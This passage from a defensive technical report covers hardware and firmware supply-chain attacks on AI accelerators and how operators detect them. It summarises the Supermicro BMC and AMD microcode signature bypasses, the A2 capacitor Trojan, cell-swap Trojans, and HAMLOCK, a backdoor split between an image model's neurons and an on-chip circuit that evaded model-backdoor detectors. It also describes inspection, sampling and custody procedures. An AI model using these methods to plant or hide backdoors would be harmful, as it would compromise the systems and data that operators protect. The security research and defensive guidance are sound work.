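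Supermicro's BMCs checked firmware signatures, but the uploaded image itself specified which regions the signature covered. According to The Hacker News (2025), the BMC gets the public key from its flash chip, reads a table in the image that lists the signed regions, and hashes those regions to verify the signature. An attacker could put malicious code in the usual place, store an unmodified copy of the genuine code in a spare part of the image, and alter the table so that the BMC hashed the genuine code but installed the malicious code.

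This flaw first became public in January 2025. Supermicro added checks on the table, and the security firm Binarly got around them. Supermicro then added more checks, and Binarly got around those too, which led to CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007. Ivanov (2026) gives Binarly's account in *Have you patched?*. One set of fixes removed checks that an earlier set had added. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* lists more than 100 affected boards and modules and rates both flaws 7.2 out of 10. An attacker must have administrator rights on the BMC or trick an administrator into installing the file. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the attacker would then control the BMC, even after a restart, and have access to the host's operating system. Supermicro knows of no malicious use of the flaws.

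The January 2026 patches finally required the important regions to be at fixed locations, and Ivanov found no way around them from outside. On one of the two boards he examined, however, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the older ones ran in a more protected environment. An attacker who already fully controls the BMC might therefore bypass the new checks. Supermicro also kept the same signing keys, so its BMCs reject the vulnerable old images only because those images have a different layout.

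Attackers could exploit CVE-2025-12007 even when the board's root-of-trust feature was on. A hash of the whole flash chip can be checked without relying on any table in the image, so it would probably have exposed the altered code if a separate chip had computed it and the operator had compared it with a reference value.

### AMD's reused example key

Microcode controls how a processor carries out instructions, and AMD's processors also require a valid signature on microcode patches. Like the boot ROM described earlier, they check a hash of AMD's public key before using the key. Google researchers found that the hash was weak, and *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation.

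AMD had used CMAC as a hash function, although it was designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key. A secure hash function has no secret key, and finding two inputs with the same output is infeasible. With CMAC, anyone who knows the key can adjust a different input to produce the same output. Every processor needs the key to check a patch, so extracting it from one chip would have let an attacker target every other chip that used it. Extraction was unnecessary because AMD had used an example key from a public NIST document, and kept it from the first generation of Zen processors to at least the fourth.

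The researchers forged public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and patches with the same signatures as genuine ones. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could use such a patch to break SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for virtual machines. SEV-SNP is one of the TEEs that NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on, so a flaw in the AMD processor's signature check could expose weights on a GPU even if the GPU's firmware is sound.

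Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024, and AMD sent its customers a fix in December. The fix uses a secure hash function, and AMD says a virtual machine can confirm through attestation that the fix is present. In April 2025, AMD added its fifth generation to the affected products. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating-system update alone can't solve the problem, because the server maker has to supply new boot firmware. Without that firmware, the processor can't load the newest microcode and misses later security fixes. Customers who rent servers can't install the boot firmware themselves, so they should set a minimum version in their verifier.

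### The certificates stolen from NVIDIA

Even a perfect signature check fails if someone steals the signing key. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and published some of the stolen data, including two certificates for signing Windows drivers and programs. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that malware with NVIDIA's signature appeared a few hours after a researcher pointed out the danger. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) adds that administrators could block the certificates with a custom policy while they waited for Microsoft to revoke them.

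The stolen certificates were for Windows software, and the reports don't mention any theft of the keys for GPU firmware. Such a theft would be harder to recover from. Microsoft can send every Windows computer a list of revoked certificates, but a GPU checks its firmware against values burned into fuses, so a stolen key can be replaced only if the maker included a spare key and a way to disable the old one.

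Attestation would help detect malicious firmware signed with a stolen key. The firmware would pass secure boot, but its hash would not match the published reference value. To pass attestation too, the attacker would need to sign a false reference file or persuade the operator to approve the new hash. Vendors should therefore keep the key for signing reference files separate from the key for signing firmware, and operators should keep their own copies of the hashes they have approved.

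### What a valid report proves

If the verifier makes none of these errors, a valid report proves that a device with a genuine identity key loaded particular signed firmware. That firmware may still be harmful, because an official release with a flaw or a backdoor also matches its reference values.

The hashes also describe the firmware at the time it loaded. If an attacker later takes over a network card's running program by sending it an overlong message, the hashes stay the same and the card keeps producing valid reports. Restarting the card removes malicious code that exists only in memory, but the attacker can send the message again until the vendor fixes the flaw.

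The device's report also doesn't cover its circuits. If a foundry had altered a GPU, the maker's key in it would still be valid, and an added circuit has no firmware to hash. The attacker could even have changed the part that computes the measurements. Finding such a change requires examining the chip itself.

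## Looking for hidden circuits in a chip

A hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits, usually has two parts. The trigger watches for a rare condition, and the payload does the damage once that condition occurs. One invented line of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, can contain both:

```verilog
if (data_in == SECRET) privileged <= 1;
```

The trigger compares incoming data with a secret value. Until that value arrives, the chip behaves normally. When it arrives, the payload gives whoever sent the data full control of the processor. Other payloads could leak a key or corrupt a calculation.

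### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

Suppose the secret value is 64 bits long, as in the earlier fuzzing example. A random value matches it with probability 1/2⁶⁴, so the chance of at least one match in n tests is

1 − (1 − 1/2⁶⁴)ⁿ

A tester who tried a billion random values every second for a year would have a 0.17% chance of setting off the Trojan. A thousand such testers would together have about an 82% chance. If the attacker required two secret values in a row, the thousand testers' chance would fall to roughly one in 10¹⁹.

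An attacker who adds the Trojan to the hardware description can write it in plain code, but reviewers can find it there. An attacker at the foundry avoids that review but sees only the shapes in the layout file and has to work out what each wire does. The new circuit must also fit into existing gaps, though there are usually plenty. According to *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers build logic, typically fill only 60–70% of the space.

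*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who only replaces some cells in the layout file with others from the same library. The attacker could be someone who intercepts the file or a single employee with access to it, and does not need to control the whole foundry.

### A2, a trigger made from a capacitor

Yang and colleagues added their Trojan to the finished layout of the OR1200, a simple open-source processor, and had the chips made in a 65-nanometre process. Their trigger is a tiny capacitor that takes some charge from a nearby wire each time the wire changes value. The charge leaks away, so occasional changes have no effect. After about 7 to 14 changes in quick succession, the capacitor holds enough charge to activate the payload, which gives the running program full control of the processor.

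The team chose a wire that changes when a program divides by zero, because normal programs almost never do that repeatedly. An attacker's program could do it on purpose, without special rights. This trigger and a second one that needed activity on two wires worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. None of the five ordinary benchmark programs set off either trigger.

The capacitor trigger in the chip image measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, on a chip of 2.1 square millimetres. A similar trigger made from digital logic took 91 cells. In simulations, the capacitor trigger used at most 0.5 microwatts, while the processor used 16 to 24 milliwatts running the benchmarks. The processor's measured power varied by 3 microwatts in either direction, which would hide the trigger's power use.

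Reviewing the hardware description would not reveal A2, because the attacker adds it later. Ordinary digital simulators would miss it too, since they model ones and zeros, not the charge on a capacitor. Simulating the electrical behaviour of a whole processor is impractical, so the team had to build chips to prove that the attack worked.

A GPU would be a harder target. Yang and colleagues knew the OR1200's design and had prepared its layout themselves, whereas a foundry employee would have to find one useful wire and one useful bit in a far larger chip. The five benchmarks are also a small sample of normal software. But A2 worked in real silicon, so it is stronger evidence than the many Trojans that exist only in simulation. Many earlier defences assumed that Trojans consist of digital logic, so Hou, He and colleagues responded to A2 with a detection system on the chip itself, described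 in *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (2018).

### HAMLOCK, a backdoor split between model and chip

On an AI chip, the attacker can simplify what the Trojan has to do by also altering the model. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026, introduces such an attack.

An ordinary model backdoor makes an image classifier give the wrong answer whenever a picture contains a certain mark. The model both recognises the mark and changes the answer, so detection tools can find traces of these steps in the model. HAMLOCK instead alters one to three neurons, the model's basic computing units, so that they produce unusually high values when the mark appears. On its own, the altered model still gives the right answer. A small circuit on the chip checks a few bits of those values, and when the values are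 high, another circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer above the others.

The team used a square of 3 by 3 pixels as the mark and tested the attack on four standard sets of images:

| Images | Models | Success, one neuron | Success, three neurons | Largest loss of accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | VGG-16, ResNet-18 | 100% | 97% | 1.0 points |
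| CIFAR-10, small photographs | VGG-16, ResNet-18 | 100% | 94–96% | 1.8 points |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | VGG-16, ResNet-18 | 100% | 93–97% | 2.8 points |

Without the malicious circuits, the altered models gave the attacker's answer for at most 0.6% of marked images.

The circuits took up 71 square micrometres for one neuron and 100 for three, in a 45-nanometre process. That is at most 0.1% of the area of the smallest of the three accelerator designs and less than 0.004% of the largest. The circuits increased power use by up to 3.4% in the smallest design and by 0.05% or less in the others. These figures are estimates from design software, since the team did not manufacture the chips. The team also did not try to detect the circuits, so its claim that normal manufacturing variation would hide them is a prediction. A 3.4% increase in power use seems large enough to be worth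 looking for.

The team then ran several detection tools on the altered models alone. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes a model change its answer, but no such pattern existed, because the model by itself classified marked images correctly. MNTD looks for statistical signs of tampering, and changes to so few neurons did not stand out. Both tools missed every altered model, but they also missed DFBA, an ordinary model backdoor tested for comparison, so the result is as much evidence of the tools' limits as of HAMLOCK's stealth.

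Two other tools, IBD-PSC and TED, examine how a model processes each image. They caught 81–100% of the images marked for DFBA but did no better than chance at telling HAMLOCK's marked images from clean ones. Retraining the models didn't remove the HAMLOCK backdoor either. The one-neuron version still succeeded every time, and the three-neuron version succeeded at least about 90% of the time. The model already classified marked images correctly, so there was no error that would lead retraining to change the altered neurons.

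HAMLOCK concerns custom chips for edge devices, such as cars and sensors. Amgain and colleagues left GPUs out of their study, and nobody has shown the attack on a data-centre accelerator. The attack is easiest on a chip built for one model, where the same circuit always computes the same neuron. On a chip that runs many models, the supplier's software would have to route the altered neuron's work to a circuit with the Trojan. A data-centre GPU divides each calculation among thousands of circuits, which makes that routing harder.

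A data centre's operator also loads the weights itself and can check their hash, so a chip supplier could not easily alter them unnoticed. But that check would not help if the attacker had altered a public model before the operator downloaded it.

Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, said in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* that the triggering method should also work for language models on custom accelerators, and that the team is developing such attacks. Bhunia recommends inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. An operator could also rerun a sample of real requests on another make of chip, which would lack the payload circuit and so give a different answer to a marked input. This would catch an attack only if the sample included a marked input.

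### Checking the design before manufacture

If a Trojan is in the hardware description, reviewers have a reasonable chance of finding it. They can look for circuits that no test has activated and for signals that almost never affect anything else. Both searches produce false alarms, because error-handling circuits also run rarely.

Formal information-flow tracking does not require guessing the trigger. A tool labels data from an untrusted source and follows the label through the circuit. A gate passes the label on only if the labelled input can affect its output. For example, if the trusted input to an AND gate is fixed at 0, the output is always 0 and the label goes no further.

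For the line of Verilog above, the reviewer would state a rule that outside data must never affect `privileged`. A formal tool checks the rule for every possible input at once, so it would find the forbidden connection without knowing the 64-bit value. This works much better than random testing if the rule is right and the circuit is small enough for the tool to analyse. The tool would probably miss HAMLOCK, because a neuron's value is supposed to affect the model's answer. It could not find A2, because A2 does not appear in the hardware description.

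Writing rules and tests takes experts a long time, and AI models can now do some of this work. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) applies an automated workflow to one module of NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator design from NVIDIA. The module receives configuration requests and forwards them to the rest of the accelerator, including the parts that read and write memory.

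The workflow identified what the module had to protect, matched it to a known type of weakness, wrote tests and ran them in simulation. The module accepted all 31 test requests. It forwarded 30 of them to working parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission, and the other was for an unused address. The module could not check permission because the 50-bit request format has no field for the sender's privileges.

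This is a missing check in one module, not a Trojan. It becomes a vulnerability only if untrusted senders can reach the module, which depends on the chip around it. Hasan and colleagues suggest blocking unauthorised requests before they arrive, or adding the sender's identity to each request. Their study shows that AI can take a hardware review from the design files to a working test, but it didn't measure how many weaknesses the workflow missed, and it included no hidden Trojan for the workflow to find.

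NVIDIA does not publish the designs of its data-centre GPUs, so a buyer cannot repeat this exercise on an H100. The buyer can instead ask for a Scope 2 review, in which outside experts read the hardware description, and can ask which rules those experts checked formally.

### Electrical fingerprints

After manufacture, testers can measure a chip's power use, temperature and signal delays and compare them with those of a clean chip. This method is cheap and does not damage the chip. Yang and colleagues note that it works well against large Trojans in simple circuits where testers can try every input.

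Measuring power use and timing to find hidden circuits works much less well on an accelerator. An H100 can draw 700 watts, more than a billion times as much as the trigger circuit in the A2 attack. That trigger also slowed the wire it was attached to by only 1.2 picoseconds, in a processor with a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds. Testers could look for such effects in one small region at a time, but they would need to know roughly where to look.

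They also need a clean chip for comparison. If someone altered the masks, every chip has the same Trojan and the same fingerprint.

### Electron-microscope imaging

An electron microscope can show the individual cells, but preparing the chip destroys it. Technicians grind or etch away the back of the chip until the cells are visible, then take many images and join them. Software uses the layout file to find which cell should be at each position, then compares the image of that position with other examples of the same cell.

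In 2023, Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips from different manufacturing generations and published the images. Each chip contained six logic cells that differed from its layout file. Dorschel and colleagues later analysed the same images with a new method:

| Process | Cells replaced | Found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
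| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

Puschner and colleagues found 21 of the 24 replaced cells, with 496 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by eye. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, and it was unclear whether poor images or the cells themselves caused the misses.

Dorschel and colleagues compared the positions of vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. They combined images of up to 50 cells of each type to remove noise, then scored the similarity of two types as the share of their vias that matched. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75. This method found every replaced cell, but on the 65-nanometre chip it mistook thousands of bright specks for vias. The researchers suggest using the older method alongside it when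 the images are poor.

The 24 replacements were a fairly easy test, because Puschner and colleagues had not picked cells that look alike. In the 28-nanometre library, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that do different jobs but have identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each. Most of the look-alikes do opposite jobs, such as a buffer, which passes on a signal unchanged, and an inverter, which swaps 1s and 0s.

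To show how much damage such a swap could do, the team altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor core. Replacing two cells in the 28-nanometre version gave every program full control of the processor. The team did not manufacture the altered chip. The Trojan has no trigger, so a tester could easily catch it by trying any forbidden operation, which the processor would allow. Hiding it from such tests would take more replacements.

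A sharper microscope would not solve this problem, because the cells' visible shapes are the same. Some techniques can show how the manufacturer treated the silicon to make each transistor, which may distinguish the cells, but using them on a whole chip would be expensive. Avoiding the look-alike cells in the design is far cheaper. When the team excluded nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre design, the chip's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer resemble any cell in the design.

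### Infrared light and X-rays

Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back without destroying it. Huang, whose estimates of implant costs appeared earlier, has proposed inspecting chips this way while they are still on the board. The light has a wavelength of about one micrometre and cannot resolve details much smaller than that. An infrared image might show a substituted chip or a large added circuit, but it could not show that someone had swapped one logic cell for another in a modern accelerator.

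X-ray ptychography produces much sharper images. A narrow X-ray beam scans the chip in overlapping spots, a detector records the scattering patterns, and software calculates an image from them. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional picture of the wiring. In principle, an inspector could check a chip and still use it afterward, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray imaging at this resolution has so far needed a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that few laboratories have.

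| Method | Damage to the chip | Time | Resolution | Trusted design file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review and information-flow tracking | None | Long expert review before manufacture | Every gate in the design, but nothing added later | Checks the file itself |
| Electrical fingerprints | None | Short | Whole chip or region; misses small circuits | Not needed, but needs a clean chip |
| Electron microscope | Destroys it | Long imaging, then about a day of analysis for the 28 nm test chip | Individual cells | Needed |
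| Infrared imaging | None if the back of the chip is accessible | Short | About a micrometre | Needed, unless there is a clean chip |
| X-ray ptychography | None in principle | Long, and limited by access to a synchrotron | Fine wiring | Needed |

### What is feasible for a leading-edge accelerator

The main chip in an H100 measures 814 square millimetres. If each pixel covers 5 by 5 nanometres and the microscope records 10 million pixels a second, imaging one layer would take about 38 days without a break. A vendor or a government could do this for a few chips, especially with several microscopes, but not as a routine check.

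Imaging only the most sensitive circuits would be much faster. If the root of trust and the circuits that block host access to memory occupied 4 square millimetres, the same microscope would need less than five hours. The inspector would miss a Trojan anywhere else, but the operator's other checks rely on these circuits.

The public tests also stop at 28 nanometres, and the H100 is made on a much finer process. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink, but this is a reasonable guess based on only one 28-nanometre library. The imaging method might also need changes for such small cells.

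Destroying one chip to inspect it can still be worthwhile, because it could reveal a change to the masks. It provides much less evidence about a Trojan present in only a few units.

An operator can't do most of this work alone, because the vendor keeps the layout file secret. It can ask the vendor to do it, and the two must agree on the cheapest measures before tapeout. The vendor should exclude look-alike cells from the design and sign the layout file so that the foundry can detect any change made in transit. For each new set of masks, an independent laboratory should image the root of trust on at least one finished chip and compare it with that file. This would give good protection against someone who tampers with the file or the masks, but none against a dishonest vendor, which could put the Trojan in the file before signing it.

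## Inspecting cards and servers on delivery

Detailed imaging destroys a chip, so operators can't use it on cards they plan to install. When the hardware arrives, they have to rely on cheaper checks, mostly for changes made after the chip left the foundry, such as a swapped component, an added circuit or altered firmware.

### Interception in transit

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal US National Security Agency (NSA) article that Edward Snowden had leaked. The article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), explains how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to its targets. Staff diverted the shipments to a secret location, installed beacons (implants that later contact the agency over the network), then repackaged the devices and sent them on. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and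 bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identifies the device in one photograph as a Cisco router.

One shipment was for the internet backbone of Syria's telecoms company. According to the NSA article, a beacon made contact only after several months. The agency then found that a mobile network used the same backbone and began collecting records of who called whom and from where.

This is strong evidence because the agency wrote it for its own staff. It concerns network equipment, not accelerators, but AI servers are shipped in much the same way. According to a caption, a "load station" implants the beacon, which suggests that staff loaded software and did not solder anything. If so, an X-ray of the router would have looked normal.

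Hardware implants have also escaped notice for years. *5G Hardware Supply Chain Security Through Physical Measurements* (Booth, Dowell and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Soviet Union intercepted electric typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and added circuits that transmitted each keystroke. Crypto Museum counts 16 altered typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad, in use between 1976 and 1984, with the implant hidden inside a hollow support bracket. The Americans started looking only after another government found an implant in its own embassy and warned them.

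### Custody records and seals

Acceptance starts with checking the shipment's history, before anyone opens a crate. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) describes how the NSA protected replacement electronic equipment on its way to the US embassy in Moscow in 1984. The NSA used plastic bags that the Soviet Union could not reproduce, and staples and seals with microscopic markings. Light sensors recorded when anyone opened a trailer door, and two couriers flew with the cargo. As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with the shipment.

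An AI operator can copy the cheaper measures. The supplier closes each crate with a numbered seal, takes close-up photographs of it and sends them separately from the goods. A small recorder inside the crate logs light and movement. On arrival, staff compare the seal with its photographs before they cut it, and compare the log with the carrier's tracking record. An unexplained gap of a day is a good reason to inspect the whole shipment, although a carrier that cooperates with a state could supply a false record.

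A seal is useful only if the attacker cannot get another one. Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014) reports Greenwald's claim that the NSA closed its packages with a factory seal. A maker's standard tape is therefore weak evidence that a package has not been opened. Even a perfect seal cannot show what happened before the supplier applied it.

### The acceptance procedure

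The remaining checks start on the outside of the machine and move inwards. Staff should finish the visual and X-ray checks before they switch anything on, because malicious firmware could erase itself once it runs.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Custody records and seals | Opened crates, unexplained delays | Copied seals, tampering before sealing |
| 2. Weight and visual check | Missing or dummy parts, clumsy soldering | Small implants, good counterfeits |
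| 3. X-ray comparison | Added or substituted components | Altered firmware, changes to a chip's circuits |
| 4. Electrical tests | Poor counterfeits, extra load on a signal line | Implants that draw very little power |
| 5. Firmware inventory | Unapproved versions, swapped parts that have identity keys | Parts that cannot prove their identity |
| 6. Reinstallation of known firmware | Malicious code in rewritable memory | Boot ROM, added hardware |
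| 7. Security-feature tests | Missing protection, debugging left on | Backdoors with a secret trigger |

**Weight and appearance.** Weighing an eight-GPU server can show that a GPU is missing, but not that somebody added a one-gram implant, because the server weighs more than 100 kilograms. Labels are also weak evidence. In a smuggling case that GZERO Media describes, the accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Someone who can remove a label can probably attach another, so staff should check the printed serial number against the device's own identity key.

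**X-rays.** Inspectors need an X-ray of a clean card for comparison, because the maker's drawings may not match the hardware. The NSA found that diagrams of the embassy's equipment often did not match the machines that arrived. It therefore X-rayed and took apart every replacement before shipping it, and stored the results for later inspections.

An image of the same card before shipment is the best reference, because it removes the normal variation between cards. Without one, the operator can buy a few cards through different sellers and compare them. This comparison would not reveal a component added to every card at the factory.

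Human inspectors also miss things. The Beachwood Reporter, quoting *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that a technician noticed a small coil in a typewriter's power switch after tens of thousands of X-rays had revealed nothing. Software can now compare images, which avoids inspector fatigue, but a modern server board has far more parts than a typewriter, and heat sinks and metal brackets obscure some of them.

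Electrical tests measure resistance, power use and how signals reflect along the board's wires. Booth and colleagues found that such measurements are hard to evaluate because the industry lacks standard test articles, which are samples with known alterations that would show how much a method detects. An operator can make its own by paying a laboratory to alter several cards and mixing them into a delivery without telling the inspectors. The operator can then judge how far to trust a clean result by the share of altered cards the inspectors find.

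**Firmware inventory.** Staff start the server on an isolated network and collect the version and hash of every piece of firmware, using attestation where the part supports it. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates a way to check the components as well. The manufacturer stores a signed record of the machine's parts, serial numbers and firmware in the machine, and the buyer's software compares that record with what it finds. The project used laptops and servers from Dell, HP and others.

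The comparison is only as reliable as the identity each part reports. NCC Group's *Dell Technologies Secured Component Verification* (2021) notes that many components from outside suppliers could not yet strongly prove their identity. A substitute for such a part could report the expected serial number. An implant that reports nothing would not appear in the inventory.

**Reinstallation.** The operator then overwrites all rewritable firmware with its approved release, even if the version number is already correct. If the NSA's beacons were software, this step might have removed them. But malicious firmware may control the update process and falsely report that the new version was installed. For the most sensitive parts, staff can write the flash chip directly with an external programmer and read it back.

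**Security features.** Finally, staff run the tests agreed in the purchase contract, such as trying to read protected GPU memory from the host or load unsigned firmware onto the card. Testing a few cards is enough, but the operator should check the debug setting on every card, because settings can vary and an engineering sample with debugging enabled could end up in a normal shipment.

Staff should also watch what a new server tries to contact while it is isolated. A week without any attempts is only weak evidence that it hasn't been tampered with, because the Syrian beacon took months to make contact.

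### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Few companies publish how they check their own servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process for a service launched in 2024 that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. During manufacture, Apple inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch.

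Apple thoroughly rechecks each server when it reaches the data centre. Several teams compare data from independent sources while an outside observer monitors the process. A server that passes receives a certificate for its keys, and customers' devices will not send data to a server without one.

The images give Apple the kind of reference the NSA had to create for itself, which should make tampering in transit much harder to hide. They would not expose an implant inside a chip package, or one that was already in the design Apple uses for comparison. Apple also designs the main chip and controls the assembly, whereas a buyer of NVIDIA servers would need the server maker's agreement to photograph the boards before closing the chassis. The buyer should get that agreement in the purchase contract.

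Apple has also published quarterly audit reports on this process, each covering the previous 12 months. The latest covers the year to April 2026. Such an audit can show that staff followed the procedure, but not that the procedure would catch a skilled attacker.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service and cannot change old entries without detection. For components that could leak user data, at least two roots of trust from independent vendors support the software attestation, so compromising one vendor should not be enough to defeat it. The announcement does not mention imaging these servers. The ledger can reveal an unauthorised server, but not an extra component on the board of an authorised one. Apple planned to phase in the full protections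 over the summer and promised an updated security guide later in the year.

### How many cards to inspect

The software checks take mostly machine time, so an operator can run them on every unit. X-rays and electrical tests take people's time, and most operators will want to do them on a sample. If *k* cards out of *N* are altered and the operator inspects *n* at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered card is about

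1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

Suppose the operator inspects 300 of 10,000 cards:

| Altered cards | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 8, enough for one server | 22% |
| 40 | 70% |
| 100 | 95% |

Sampling works well against an attacker who alters many cards, for example at the board factory. For a large delivery, the number of inspections needed depends mainly on the fraction of cards altered. To have a 95% chance of inspecting at least one altered card, the operator needs to inspect about three divided by that fraction, or 300 cards if 1% are altered.

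These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered card they examine. If they recognise only half, the 95% falls to about 78%.

The operator, not the seller, should choose the sample, and staff should not take the cards from the top of each pallet, since an attacker could predict that. If tampering affects whole crates, spreading the sample across them helps a lot. Suppose the 10,000 cards arrive in 250 crates of 40, and somebody has altered every card in one crate. A random sample of 250 cards has about a 64% chance of including an altered one, but a sample of one random card from each crate is certain to include one.

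No reasonable sample protects against an attacker who alters a single card. The operator would have to inspect 9,500 of 10,000 cards for a 95% chance of including the altered one.

### Defences against targeted tampering

Inspecting every card may cost less than it seems. If an X-ray and its comparison take half an hour of staff time at $100 an hour, 10,000 cards would cost $500,000, or $50 each. The delay could be a bigger problem, since the work would take about seven months with one machine running continuously, or about six weeks with five. An operator could X-ray every card for its most sensitive servers and a sample of the rest.

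Another defence is to hide who is buying. Ordering through an agent and delivering to a neutral warehouse makes it harder for an attacker to know which crate to intercept. This is practical for a few dozen network cards but much less so for thousands of accelerators. NVIDIA requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them, so the company and its sales staff will know who the buyer is. Buying through unfamiliar resellers also increases the risk of counterfeits, and the buyer may lose the security terms it negotiated with the maker.

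The operator can also randomly choose where each card goes after delivery. If 500 of the 10,000 cards will serve the most sensitive model, a single altered card has a 5% chance of being among them. Apple does something similar with user requests. Each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, and the system that chooses the group does not know who the user is, so an attacker who has compromised one server cannot direct a particular person's data to it.

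Random allocation has two weaknesses. It does not help when all the cards work on the same training run, because every position is then sensitive. Also, an implant that can contact the attacker can report its location, as the beacon in Syria did when it gave the NSA more access than the agency had expected.

### Repairs, spare parts and returns

An operator that inspects the first delivery carefully can still let in altered hardware later, when failed cards are replaced. If 3% of 10,000 cards fail each year, 1,500 replacements will arrive over five years, often in small parcels addressed to a known data centre. An attacker who can make a card fail may be able to choose when its replacement is shipped.

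Boyens and colleagues illustrate the danger with a fictional company that needs replacement servers quickly. It buys them from a familiar reseller, whose technicians help install them at night. The new servers run 25% slower than the old ones and send traffic to foreign addresses. Investigators find counterfeit components and malware that has already spread to other computers.

The best way to keep staff from skipping checks on urgent replacements is to buy spares with the original order, put them through the same checks and store them under the operator's own seals. Replacements can be hard to find quickly. The US embassy in Moscow needed 250 typewriters, but the NSA could get only 50, so it replaced the ones in the most sensitive offices.

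A card that returns from repair should go through the whole procedure again, because it has been out of the operator's control. The card's earlier X-ray is a very good reference if the repairer lists the parts it replaced. If the vendor sends back a different card, its identity key will differ, and staff should treat it as new.

Cards that leave the building can also contain sensitive data. GPU memory loses its contents without power, but drives and DPU storage do not. Staff should erase keys and data before returning a part, and destroy the storage if the part is too damaged to erase. The purchase contract needs to allow this destruction, since some warranties require the customer to return the failed part intact.

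The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues also calls for physical inspections at intervals after installation. The NIST guidance it reproduces lists events that should prompt an extra inspection, including a change in packaging, specifications, factory location or seller. A buyer can learn of such changes in time only if the seller must announce them, so the notice clause for substituted parts should cover them too.

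## Judging a public claim of a backdoor

An operator may first hear of a possible backdoor from a newspaper or a government, long after installing the hardware. It must then decide whether to remove the parts, inspect them or keep using them. The accused company can't prove its innocence, because researchers have built hidden circuits in the laboratory that escape ordinary tests. An accuser who has found something can show it, so it is reasonable to expect the accuser to provide the evidence.

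Five questions help to weigh a claim:

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is present? | A named part or firmware version, and what it does | "Security risks" in a product |
| Who has examined a sample? | Named engineers who had the part in hand | People who heard about it from others |
| Can others repeat the finding? | Yes, from published images, hashes or code | Only the accuser has the evidence |
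| What could the part do from its position? | A complete route from the attacker's command to the damage | A harmful function with no way to reach it |
| Could an ordinary flaw or a documented feature explain it? | The accuser checked and ruled out both | Nobody checked |

VulnCheck's claim about the remote-control program in ZBT's routers does well on most of these. Anyone who unpacked the firmware could look for the program, so the dispute was mainly about its purpose.

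A poorly supported claim can still be true. The NSA's interception of routers, for example, stayed secret for years. Comparing firmware hashes, checking outgoing traffic and X-raying a few boards are cheap enough to do after almost any specific claim. Replacing a cluster could cost many millions, so that should wait for stronger evidence.

### Bloomberg's reports on Supermicro

Robertson and Riley (2018) reported in *The Big Hack*, for Bloomberg Businessweek, that operatives from a Chinese army unit had added chips to Supermicro motherboards during manufacture. One official told them the operation eventually affected almost 30 companies, including a major bank. Meyer (2018) summarised the report in *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships* and named Apple and American military and intelligence agencies among the targets.

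Such an implant could work in principle, because a small chip on the line between the BMC and its flash memory could alter the BMC's firmware as it loads, and the BMC has its own network port. But Bloomberg's report relied on people who described the chips, and Bloomberg provided no altered board for outsiders to examine. The day after the report appeared, Krebs on Security (2018) noted that no other account corroborated it.

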